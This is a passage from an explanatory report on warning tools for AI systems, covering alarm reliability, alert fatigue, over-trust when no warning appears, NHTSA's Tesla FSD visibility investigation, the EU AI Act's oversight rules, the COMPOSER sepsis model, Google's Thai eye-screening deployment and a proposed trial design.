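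The crossing point is uncertain. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration, using a somewhat different set of experiments and effect sizes instead of significance. They estimated the crossing point at 0.65, with an interval from 0.39 to 0.72. Only two of their 12 studies found any harm from an aid, and without those two there would have been no crossing point to estimate. Both came from the same research group and used similar flying tasks.

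The 70% refers to reliability, which in these studies means the share of all cases, flagged or not, that the aid gets right. A more common mistake is to read it as a minimum for warning precision. The pneumonia detector in the first example is right about 900 of 1,000 X-rays, so its reliability is 90%, although 84% of its warnings are false. A tool that never warned would be 98% reliable on the same X-rays. Rein and colleagues found that the reliability of software that predicts conflicts between aircraft also depended on how many correctly ignored cases they counted. The software met their 65% threshold when they included many pairs of aircraft it had correctly ignored, but not when they included none. They found no dependable link between warning precision and the benefit of an aid, so the research doesn't establish a minimum precision either.

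It is also unclear whether false alarms do more damage than missed errors. Schuler describes two flight experiments. In one, an aid prone to false alarms left people worse off than no aid. In the other, an aid with four false alarms for every miss did better than one with equal numbers of each. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* reports a baggage-screening experiment in which false alarms from a 95% reliable aid harmed performance no more than misses did.

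### Graded alarms

A graded alarm shows how likely or how serious a problem is, so operators can focus on the strongest warnings. Drug alerts are a rough test of this idea because some systems sort them by severity. The figures come from two studies in the 2006 review.

| Type of alert | Overridden: most serious | Overridden: least serious |
|---|---|---|
| Overdose, hospital | 27% | 53% |
| Contraindication, hospital | 73% | 85% |
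| Drug interaction, hospital | 85% | 93% |
| Drug interaction, primary care | 89% | 85% |

Doctors clearly gave more weight to severe overdose alerts than to milder ones, but severity made little difference for drug interaction alerts. The alerts also differed in content, so the severity grading may not explain the gaps in how doctors responded. When van der Sijs added severity levels to the text of drug alerts, doctors were better informed but overrode more alerts. That could be an improvement if the extra overrides were of trivial alerts.

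Laboratory experiments have found modest benefits from more informative alarms. In a 1988 experiment with six students, described by Schuler, a four-level alarm worked better than a simple one only when the person's other task was difficult. In a later radar simulation, a graded alarm changed how readily people reported a target but not how well they told targets apart. In Schuler's own experiments, people who knew how likely an alarm was to be true adapted to it slightly faster.

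### Fewer warnings and fewer interruptions

Studies of wearable devices show why hospitals want to limit alerts. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed 48 studies of alerts from these devices, and 30 reported mainly negative effects. In some cases, staff had switched alarms off because they had experienced alarm fatigue before.

Removing alerts lowers override rates, but the drop is weak evidence that people pay more attention to the ones that remain. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after it retired irrelevant alerts. Suppose pharmacists override 93 of 100 alerts and the hospital removes 50 that they always override. They would then override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%, without reading them any more carefully, though they would save time by having fewer alerts to dismiss.

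Agreeing on which alerts to remove is also hard. In *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, van der Sijs asked doctors and hospital pharmacists about 24 frequently overridden alerts. Turning them off for the whole hospital proved problematic because doctors differed in what they knew about the drugs, and departments in how closely they monitored patients. For example, a junior surgeon may need an alert that is useless to a heart specialist.

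Repeated warnings look safer to cut. They made up about a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts that the typical clinician in New York received. Ancker and colleagues recommend cutting them but did not test whether this would make clinicians more attentive to the rest. A warning tool for the pneumonia model could similarly show a doctor one warning per shift that the new scanner gives unreliable results, instead of flagging each of its images.

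Another option is to show a warning at the side of the screen without interrupting the user. The people Newton and colleagues interviewed quickly dismissed alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's record, because they had opened it for some other purpose. But a warning that doesn't interrupt is easy to overlook, as Okamura and Yamada found with the gauge beside their simulated drone. Van der Sijs lists such alerts as a question for further research.

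### Explaining the warning

Some warnings state their cause, such as an underexposed image. The best evidence that this helps comes from the experiments by Manzey and colleagues, where people ignored far fewer alarms when they could get more information. The benefit depends on having time to check, since it shrank when the other task became harder. People could also use the information to determine whether the alarm was true, and longer text that doesn't allow this may not have the same effect. The 2006 review found no proof that a link to background information makes doctors respond to more reminders.

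### Filters that have not met real users

Many newer proposals use AI to hide warnings that are probably false. Ndichu and colleagues found that few studies of such filters for security centres test them in real operations. Most rely on public datasets or simulations.

Misro and colleagues tested their alarm filter for home patient monitoring only in simulation. It suppressed 82 of 98 invented false alarms, such as a low oxygen reading from a loose finger probe. All 98 alarms were false, so a filter that suppressed every alarm would have scored 100%, and the test could not measure how many real emergencies this filter would hide.

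Some hospitals have tried software that learns which alerts each prescriber ignores and stops showing them. The 2026 review of alerts and nursing vigilance describes this as feasible in single-site studies. But among the heavy overriders in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, nearly a third of overrides were inappropriate. Software trained on those decisions would learn to hide some of the alerts those prescribers most needed. Experts should label the training cases instead, and the hospital should keep a random sample of hidden alerts for them to review.

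## Over-trust when no warning appears

When no warning appears beside an X-ray, the doctor cannot tell whether the tool found nothing wrong, missed a problem, or filtered out an alert as unimportant. Most cases carry no warning, so how she handles them can matter more than how she responds to warnings.

### Compliance and reliance

In *Conceptual Issues in the Study of Dynamic Hazard Warnings* (2004), Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance, which is acting when a warning appears, from reliance, which is not acting when none appears. A doctor who rereads every X-ray that a tool flags is complying with the tool. If she also stops rereading the others, she is relying on it. Many AI studies use "reliance" more loosely, to mean following a model's predictions.

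False alarms give people a reason to comply less with warnings, and missed warnings give them a reason to rely less on the absence of one. Compliance and reliance are not fully independent, however. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley found that an aid prone to false alarms reduced both.

Operators also discover false alarms much faster than missed warnings. A doctor who rereads a flagged X-ray and finds no error in the AI's reading recognizes the false alarm within a minute. After a missed warning, nothing prompts her to look again, and she may learn of the error only if the patient comes back. Experience can therefore lower her trust in the warnings without correcting how much she trusts the AI when no warning appears.

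### How much silence tells the operator

When a good detector gives no warning, the model is less likely to be wrong. In the earlier example, the model misreads 20 of 1,000 X-rays, and the detector catches 90% of errors with a 10% false-alarm rate. It gives no warning on 884 images, two of which the model has misread. The chance of an error on those images is about 0.2%, down from 2% overall, so a busy doctor can reasonably spend less time on them.

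The model was wrong on about 18% of the images that passed all three runway checks measured by Dario and colleagues, barely less than its 20% error rate across all images. The absence of a flag would therefore have given a person almost no reason to trust the model more than usual.

A detector of unfamiliar inputs gives no warning when the model misreads a familiar kind of image, such as the pneumonia hidden behind the heart, but people may still take the lack of a warning as a reason to trust the answer. In an online experiment described in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021), participants saw health predictions with a score based on dataset shift. They trusted predictions with low scores less, as a designer would want, but they also trusted predictions with high scores more and were more willing to base a medical decision on them.

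### When a tool that catches 95% of errors makes things worse

Suppose the model misreads 100 X-rays in a year. Without a warning tool, the doctor examines every image carefully and corrects 70 of the errors. The hospital then installs a tool that flags 95 of the 100 errors, and she corrects 80% of those. She now only glances at unflagged images, so she corrects just 20% of the other five errors. She corrects 76 flagged errors and one unflagged error, which leaves 23 uncorrected instead of 30, so patients are better off even though she checks much less than before.

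To find where the benefit ends, let $r$ be the share of errors the detector catches and $h$ the share of flagged errors the doctor corrects. Let $c_0$ be the share of errors she caught before the tool arrived, and $c_1$ the share of unflagged errors she catches afterwards. Total errors rise when

$$r\,h + (1-r)\,c_1 < c_0$$

With these numbers, that happens when the detector catches fewer than about 83% of errors. The table shows how many of the 100 errors remain.

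| Share of errors the detector catches | No tool | Tool, doctor still checks unflagged images carefully | Tool, doctor only glances at them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 30 | 20.5 | 23 |
| 70% | 30 | 23 | 38 |
| 40% | 30 | 26 | 56 |

A new scanner could move a detector from the first row to the last, even if nobody changed the software. The doctor would then leave almost twice as many errors uncorrected as she did with no tool, and all of the increase would come from her checking less. The hospital would have no obvious sign of trouble, because a failing detector can also give fewer warnings.

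Skilled readers can lose more accuracy from over-trust. If a doctor caught 90% of errors before using the tool and now corrects 95% of the flagged ones, the tool has to flag about 93% of errors for the doctor to do as well as before.

The calculation leaves out correct readings that the doctor wrongly overrules, some of them as a result of careful checking. The fall from 70% to 20% is also invented, but a decline in checking is plausible because people in the study by Villavicencio and colleagues opened fewer links when they saw a diagram of the model's uncertainty.

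### Whether people notice unaided

Relaxing when no warning appears would be less dangerous if operators could see for themselves that a case fell outside the model's training data. Chiang and Yin's *You'd Better Stop!* (2021) concerns reliance on models under covariate shift, the kind of change a new scanner brings. Liu, Lai and Tan's *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) compared cases inside and outside the training distribution, with almost 3,900 people recruited online.

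Each person did one of three tasks: predicting whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or naming someone's profession from a short biography. The researchers trained the AI models for the first two tasks only on defendants aged at least 25 or 26, and the model for the third only on longer biographies. Everyone judged ten cases like the training data and ten unlike it. Some worked alone, and others saw the AI's predictions and the facts that had most influenced those predictions.

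| Task | AI, familiar cases | AI, unfamiliar cases | People alone, familiar cases | People alone, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release | 68.4% | 55.0% | 60.9% | 55.9% |
| Reoffending | 65.5% | 56.1% | 60.0% | 54.5% |
| Profession | 84.1% | 76.6% | 63.5% | 68.4% |

In the two tasks about defendants, people generally agreed with the AI around 10 percentage points less often on unfamiliar cases. In the pretrial task, they were also less likely to agree with its wrong predictions on unfamiliar cases. Liu and colleagues suggest that people may recognise that the AI performs worse on such cases.

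The control group never saw the AI's predictions but also agreed with them less on younger defendants. These people cannot have been reacting to the AI's mistakes, which casts doubt on the idea that the other participants were. The simpler explanation is that people judge young defendants differently from a model trained on older ones. In the reoffending task, two of the three groups who could see the predictions showed no significant drop in agreement.

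In the biography task, there was even less sign that people noticed the AI doing worse. Its accuracy fell on the short biographies, but people agreed with it slightly more often on those than on the long ones, and they accepted its wrong predictions about as often on both. Across all three tasks, people with AI help never did significantly better than the AI alone on unfamiliar cases.

Someone who doesn't know that the training data included only defendants aged 25 or older would see nothing unusual about a 22-year-old. A radiologist would notice an image of a knee, and probably one of an infant, but might miss a slight change in contrast.

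*Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) found that without feedback on a model's performance, people decide how much to trust it partly by how often it agrees with them on cases where they feel confident. This could mislead a doctor after a scanner change, because the model may still agree with her on obvious cases while getting worse at subtle ones.

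### Tesla's warning that the cameras cannot see

A warning tool for drivers shows what can happen when a warning should appear but doesn't. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise it and take over when necessary. In mid-2021 Tesla began removing radar from its cars and relying on cameras alone. It also introduced a "degradation detection system", software meant to recognise when poor visibility has impaired FSD and to warn the driver.

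The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating FSD in October 2024 after four crashes. By March 2026, when it published *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, it had identified nine, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD had failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare and airborne dust, or had given no alert until immediately before the crash. An alert that late is useless to the driver, even if it might count as a success in a test of the detector. In some of the crashes, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

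Tesla started work on an improved detector on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led the company to under-report such crashes.

On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. The agency said its concern extended to the updated detector, and it added six more recent incidents for review. An engineering analysis is the last stage before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026).

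In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent in July, the agency asked Tesla for the detector's thresholds, counts of its false alarms and missed detections, and a list of the conditions it cannot recognise. The agency asked whether changes meant to reduce false detections had led to more missed ones. It also asked why a 2024 update turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

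In the same letter, NHTSA wrote that the drivers may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle, or that they were responsible for intervening. It asked Tesla whether 15 public statements implied more capability than the system has. One was a company post saying that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". A driver who believes that has little reason to suspect a problem in fog when no warning appears.

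The agency also requested everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". Electrek guesses from the title that the document shows radar detects hazards that cameras miss.

Tesla's answers were due on August 12. *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of them, including those on driver alerts and the trade-off between false and missed detections. By early December, the agency had not announced a recall or the end of the investigation.

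Nine crashes cannot show how often the detector works, because the investigation looked only at cars that crashed. They also cannot separate the effect of a missing alert from that of FSD itself, which gives drivers less to do even when visibility is good. But they do show that a detector can fail in the conditions it was built for and that the person depending on it may not find out in time.

### Getting people to keep checking

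Designers can try to prevent over-trust by asking operators for their own judgement before showing them the model's, or by making them wait to see it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested both designs in *To Trust or to Think*, along with a third in which people had to request the AI's advice. The 199 participants accepted wrong advice less often with these designs than when they were simply shown the advice and an explanation, but they still accepted some of it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, and the benefit went mainly to those who enjoy effortful thinking.

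Extra time alone may not improve decisions much. Liu and colleagues let some participants change facts about a case and see how the AI's prediction changed. Those participants took about 12 minutes instead of 7, and in the tasks about defendants they were more likely to call the AI's help useful, but their decisions were no better. In a car, a forced pause is not an option.

Asking the doctor for an independent judgement on every X-ray would use up the time the model is supposed to save. A hospital could instead ask for one on a random sample of unflagged images, which would also measure what the detector misses. Suppose that each month the doctor reads 200 of these images before seeing the model's output. If the model has misread 0.2% of unflagged images, she should find one error every few months. If a new scanner has raised that share to 6%, each month's sample will contain about 12 errors,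 and a doctor who spots only 70% of them will still find about eight.

Some evidence supports training people with planted errors. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses during training later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly, though not always thoroughly enough. In *To Err Is AI!* (2024), He, Bharos and Gadiraju asked people to look for flaws in an AI system. This made people rely on the AI less overall, but it did not make them better at judging when to rely on it.

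The two results may differ because people in the simulated plant could check a diagnosis against other information. Suspicion helps when it leads people to look at better evidence, but when they have none, it mostly leads them to reject right answers along with wrong ones. Training for a warning tool should also include errors the tool doesn't flag, because practice on flagged errors only teaches people to act on warnings.

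Telling operators what the detector cannot detect has the least direct evidence. The closest evidence comes from Schäfer and colleagues, whose participants relied on themselves more appropriately after guidance on the strengths of people and of the AI. A hospital could replace the blank space with a short statement, such as "Image quality and scanner type checked; diagnosis not checked". Adding this takes almost no effort, but a line that appears beside every X-ray will soon be as easy to ignore as any other repeated message.

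### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is unusual in naming automation bias. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies and unexpected performance, interpret its output correctly, and disregard the output or stop the system. The system must also enable them to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much.

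These duties do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *The National Law Review*, 2026). The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring. The later date is for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. These products included medical devices when the Act was adopted.

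*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the AI Act's awareness clause places the duty mainly on providers and gives too little attention to the design and working conditions that cause over-trust. A court would also struggle to establish whether an operator had been "aware" when making a decision.

Experiments support the objection. Professionals warned by Gaudeul and colleagues still followed a biased AI as readily as a fair one. Vicente and Matute tested a general warning, which worked inconsistently.

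The objection applies less to the rest of Article 14. A duty to make effective oversight possible could cover screen design, the time staff have for each case, and a published list of what a detector misses. How much it covers will depend largely on the technical standards that providers follow to show compliance. For instance, a standard could require a provider to plant errors that the warning tool does not flag and report how many of them operators catch, which would take more than adding a sentence about automation bias to the manual.

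## Results from hospitals that use such tools

Clinicians have used at least two AI systems that sometimes refuse to make a prediction about a real patient. COMPOSER, in San Diego, looks for early signs of sepsis, and a Google system in Thailand checked photographs for eye disease. Fewer patients died of sepsis than expected after COMPOSER was introduced, while the Google system's refusals created extra work for nurses and extra journeys for patients. Neither case shows how much the refusals themselves contributed. More broadly, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a review of 45 studies, reports that AI tools only sometimes improve clinicians' decisions, and that the reason is often unclear.

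### How COMPOSER recognises an unfamiliar patient

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the early signs are easy to miss. COMPOSER estimates an adult patient's risk every hour, unless the patient's data look too unfamiliar. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*, describe how it decides:

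1. The software collects 34 vital signs and laboratory results, along with their recent trends. It gives old measurements less weight, multiplying a value measured $\delta$ hours ago by

$$f = 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha^2 \delta/24}}\right)$$

   Training sets $\alpha$ separately for each measurement. With $\alpha = 1$, a new result counts in full and a day-old one counts 54%.

2. A neural network condenses the weighted data into a shorter list of features.
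3. The software compares this list with two reference sets from the training data, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it. The researchers chose these examples using limits on missing data and on the size of the model's error.
4. For each set, a conformal test calculates a p-value, the share of reference examples that are at least as unusual as the new patient.
5. If either p-value is above 0.05, another network calculates the risk of sepsis. If neither is, COMPOSER labels the patient "indeterminate" for that hour and gives no prediction.

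The cause could be a rare condition, a typing error or too many missing tests, and the label does not distinguish between them.

### Fewer false alarms, for several possible reasons

Shashikumar and colleagues tested COMPOSER on records from intensive care units and emergency departments at two American medical centres. The study's records, including those used for training, covered 515,720 patients. The table shows how often COMPOSER withheld a prediction across all the test groups. It also compares COMPOSER with a simpler neural network on records from the centre that supplied no training data.

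| | Intensive care | Emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Hours labelled indeterminate, no sepsis approaching | 25–28% | 14–16% |
| Hours labelled indeterminate, sepsis approaching | 12–14% | 7–10% |
| False alarms per patient-hour, simpler network | 0.296 | 0.172 |
| False alarms per patient-hour, COMPOSER | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| Alarms that were correct, simpler network | 23.0% | 13.0% |
| Alarms that were correct, COMPOSER | 24.3% | 13.4% |

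In a 20-bed intensive care unit, these rates amount to about six false alarms an hour with the simpler network and fewer than one with COMPOSER. In a typical test group, COMPOSER labelled every hour before sepsis indeterminate, and so gave no warning, for only about 1% of the patients who developed it.

The label probably accounts for only part of the drop in false alarms. The simpler network also lacked COMPOSER's way of weighting old measurements. In intensive care, the simpler network wrongly flagged 33% of the hours when sepsis was not approaching, compared with about 9% for COMPOSER. COMPOSER set aside 25% to 28% of those hours, so the label could explain the whole difference only if nearly all the hours set aside would otherwise have caused false alarms. That is unlikely, because patients with a lot of missing data can also get misleadingly low scores.

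The figures are also hard to reconcile. In intensive care, false alarms fell by about 85%, but the share of alarms that were correct barely rose. If both figures counted the same alarms, correct alarms must have fallen by about 84%, even though the researchers compared the models at a sensitivity of about 80%. They probably counted alarms differently for the two measures.

Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how staff should treat a patient whose result is indeterminate differently from a low-risk one. They suggest separate messages for different causes, so that a message about missing data, for example, could prompt a doctor to order more tests. They also suggest tracking the share of indeterminate cases each week or month, because a rise could mean that the model needs retraining.

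### Deaths after the alert arrived

In December 2022, two emergency departments in San Diego began using COMPOSER to alert nurses to possible sepsis. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 705 days before the change with 1,152 from the 145 days after it. When a nurse opened the record of a patient whose score was above the threshold, an alert appeared with the main reasons for the score. The nurse could reply that she did not suspect an infection, that treatment was already under way, or that she would notify a doctor immediately. Nurses gave the last reply more than half the time.

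After the change, 9.5% of the patients with sepsis died in hospital. A statistical model based on the earlier period, adjusted for age, severity, season and other factors, predicted that 11.4% would have died without the alert. The difference of 1.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5) is a relative fall of 17%, or about 22 fewer deaths. The share of patients who received the full recommended treatment was also 5 percentage points higher than predicted.

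The observed death rate before the change was 10.3%, and it fell by 0.8 points, or about 8%. More than half of the estimated benefit therefore comes from the prediction that deaths would otherwise have risen. A rise was plausible because the later period covered the winter, when sepsis patients tend to do worse. But both departments started using the alert at the same time, so there was no similar department without it to check the prediction against. Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals.

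The alert may also have changed which patients counted as having sepsis. The study's definition required a blood culture and at least four days of intravenous antibiotics. If alerts led doctors to test and treat more people with mild illness, some of those people could have been counted as sepsis patients, lowering the average death rate. The departments recorded about 7.2 sepsis patients a day before the alert and 7.9 after it. This effect is possible but unproven, since winter infections could explain the increase and the two groups had similar severity scores. Boussina and colleagues did not measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics.

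Even if COMPOSER saved all 22 lives, the study could not show that the "indeterminate" label saved any of them, because it compared the whole system with no system. The system also included a risk model, an alert, months of preparation, staff training and a quick way for nurses to message doctors. A version that gave every patient a score might have done as well, or it might have raised so many false alarms that nurses stopped responding.

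The label also seems to have been used to filter alarms, not to warn staff. Boussina and colleagues describe an alert for high scores but no message for indeterminate patients. If none was sent, a nurse would have seen no difference between a patient COMPOSER could not assess and one it had assessed as low-risk. A visible label might have reduced this problem.

The alerts rarely interrupted nurses, who each received an average of 1.65 per month. Nurses closed only about 6% of alerts without replying, and their responses stayed steady for five months. With so few alerts, however, these results are little evidence of whether nurses would tire of a tool that interrupted them every day.

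### Sending middling scores to a language model

Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, added a language model to COMPOSER to handle patients with risk scores between 0.5 and 0.75, a range in which many alarms had been false. COMPOSER classifies these patients' data as familiar, unlike the data of patients it labels indeterminate, but their scores don't clearly show whether they are developing sepsis.

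The language model, Mixtral 8x7B, searches the doctors' notes for signs such as fever or a suspected bacterial infection. A separate calculation uses these signs to rank 19 possible diagnoses, including heart failure and other conditions that resemble sepsis. An alert goes out if severe sepsis is among the top five and the notes suggest a bacterial infection. It also goes out, regardless of the notes, if the score is above 0.75.

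On data from past patients, the share of alerts that were correct rose from 22.6% to 52.9%, while the share of sepsis patients found stayed at about 72%. Results were similar when the system ran on live data from 754 emergency visits in May and June 2024. No nurse saw its alerts, so the test could not measure any effect on care.

The researchers also counted alerts in a way that favoured the new system. An alert for a patient with sepsis counted as correct if severe sepsis was among the top five diagnoses, but an alert for a patient without sepsis counted as false only if severe sepsis ranked first. A needless alert with severe sepsis ranked third would therefore not have counted against the system, so the true precision may be lower than 52.9%.

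Two doctors reviewed 50 of the false alerts and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time. A doctor might well want to know about those patients, even though they did not meet the definition of sepsis.

### Refusals in Thai eye clinics

Google's system screened for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (*MIT Technology Review*, 2020). Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist, and results took up to ten weeks. The AI could in principle give a result within ten minutes.

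Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses using a deep learning system at 11 Thai clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. The system refused to assess images below a set quality, and the clinics often could not meet that standard. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their images.

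A patient with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which for some meant missing work or arranging a long journey. Nurses were frustrated, especially when they thought the image showed a healthy eye, and they sometimes spent time retaking or editing photographs. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that each upload took 60 to 90 seconds, so trying again could mean another wait. According to NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*, some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because of concerns about the time, cost and travel involved.

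Chow's rule, which weighs the cost of an error against the cost of a review, helps explain why the refusals caused so much trouble. Suppose a wrong reading costs $1,000 on average. If a specialist can check the image remotely for $10, the system should refuse whenever the chance of error is above 1%. If a refusal costs the patient and the health service $100 in travel and lost work, the system should refuse only when the chance of error is above 10%. A quality threshold that suits a well-equipped hospital can therefore be too strict for a rural clinic, even if the model performs equally well in both.

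The researchers then made refusals less burdensome for patients, although the AI still refused some images. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that specialists began reviewing rejected images alongside the patient's records before deciding whether the patient needed to go to another clinic. Previously, a refusal sent the patient there automatically.

A study summarised by the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2023) shows that a planned next step can resolve most refusals. Of 1,052 patients, 45% needed drops to widen their pupils before staff could get usable images. After the drops, 91.7% of all patients had usable images.

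*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) later tested the Thai system on 7,651 patients at nine sites. The system detected 91.4% of the patients whose sight was at risk, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked the images. The study referred 31.5% of patients, but this figure combines referrals for disease, poor vision and unusable images, so it does not show whether refusals had become less of a burden. *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a commentary by Yuan and Lee (2022), describes several possible benefits of the system, including more objective decisions about unusable images, as "implied but unproven".

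### Trials that vary the warning

No trial published by early December 2026 appears to have varied the warning in a working hospital while keeping the model the same. Several randomised trials come closer to isolating the warning than the COMPOSER study does, but they use simulated work. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues had pharmacists do mock medication checks online with AI that shows its uncertainty.

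*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, had 72 doctors assess six written cases with help from a language model. Its registration by the Lahore University of Management Sciences describes a prompt that combines the model's general accuracy with a signal about each case, so any benefit could come from either part.

UCSF, a medical university in San Francisco, has registered a trial in which clinicians will assess eight written cases of chest pain or breathlessness with AI predictions. Some predictions will include a 95% interval, and some will be deliberately misleading, so the trial can test whether the interval helps clinicians recover from bad advice. It cannot show how they would respond after months of seeing such intervals.

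### A trial that would isolate the warning

Suppose a group of hospitals uses the pneumonia model from the earlier examples. A trial could randomly assign each ward to one of three versions:

- the model alone
- the model with warnings from the detector
- the model with equally many warnings, placed on X-rays at random

The detector would run in every ward, but only one group of wards would see its warnings. Researchers could then compare the same kinds of X-ray across all three versions. Experts who did not know where the warnings had appeared would establish the right answers.

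The trial should assign whole wards, not individual X-rays, because warnings on some images affect how doctors read the rest. An image without a warning can reassure a doctor only if she knows that warnings exist.

The table gives invented results for 10,000 X-rays under each version. The model misreads 300, and the detector flags 1,000, including 180 of those 300. Wrong decisions include model errors that doctors accept and correct readings that they overrule.

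| Wrong decisions by doctors | Model alone | Detector's warnings | Random warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the 1,000 X-rays the detector flags | 100 | 60 | 95 |
| On the other 9,000 | 80 | 100 | 78 |
| All X-rays | 180 | 160 | 173 |

The detector's warnings prevent 20 wrong decisions compared with the model alone, the figure a hospital needs when deciding whether to buy the tool. Random warnings prevent seven, perhaps because they remind doctors that the model can be wrong. The detector prevents the other 13 by putting warnings on the right X-rays.

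Doctors make 40 fewer wrong decisions on flagged X-rays but 20 more on unflagged ones, which suggests that they trust the model too much when no warning appears. Because total errors still fall by 20, the increase is visible only when researchers report the two kinds of X-ray separately. The hospital could try to reduce these added errors while keeping the warnings.

Placing warnings on X-rays at random also allows a comparison within the same wards, because X-rays with and without a warning should be equally difficult on average. If doctors overrule correct AI readings more often when they see a warning, the warning is the likely cause.

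Reporting results separately for each group of patients would show who benefits. A detector might flag many children's X-rays and help their doctors catch errors, while missing most errors on X-rays of women over 80. An overall improvement could hide that difference. Researchers should choose the groups in advance and include enough patients from each.

Monthly results would help explain any alert fatigue. If doctors gradually stop responding to random warnings but keep responding to the detector's, they are probably discounting warnings that have proved useless. If their responses fall equally in both groups of wards, habituation or workload is a more likely cause. A growing number of errors on unflagged X-rays would suggest that doctors are increasingly relying on the absence of a warning. The trial should also continue through a change such as a new scanner, when the detector matters most.

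Random warnings raise an ethical problem because they could lead a doctor to reject a correct reading. The hospitals could limit them to X-rays that a second doctor also reads, and tell all staff that some wards get random warnings without saying which wards. Doctors might then take real warnings less seriously, so the trial could underestimate the benefit of real warnings.

A trial of COMPOSER would need four groups of departments. The first would give every patient a score, and the second would silently withhold scores for unfamiliar patients. The third would show nurses the word "indeterminate" for those patients, and the fourth would show it for patients chosen at random. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether telling nurses about a withheld score helps, apart from the effect of withholding scores on false alarms.

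Such a trial should count correct decisions as well as deaths, because detecting a difference in deaths would require far more patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 11.4% to 9.5%, a trial would need about 4,100 sepsis patients for each version. Testing three versions would take more than four years at the rate the two San Diego departments recorded such patients, and assigning whole departments to each version would take longer. The calculation assumes that the warning alone saves as many lives as the whole system appeared to. If the warning accounted for a third of the effect, the trial would need about nine times as many patients.
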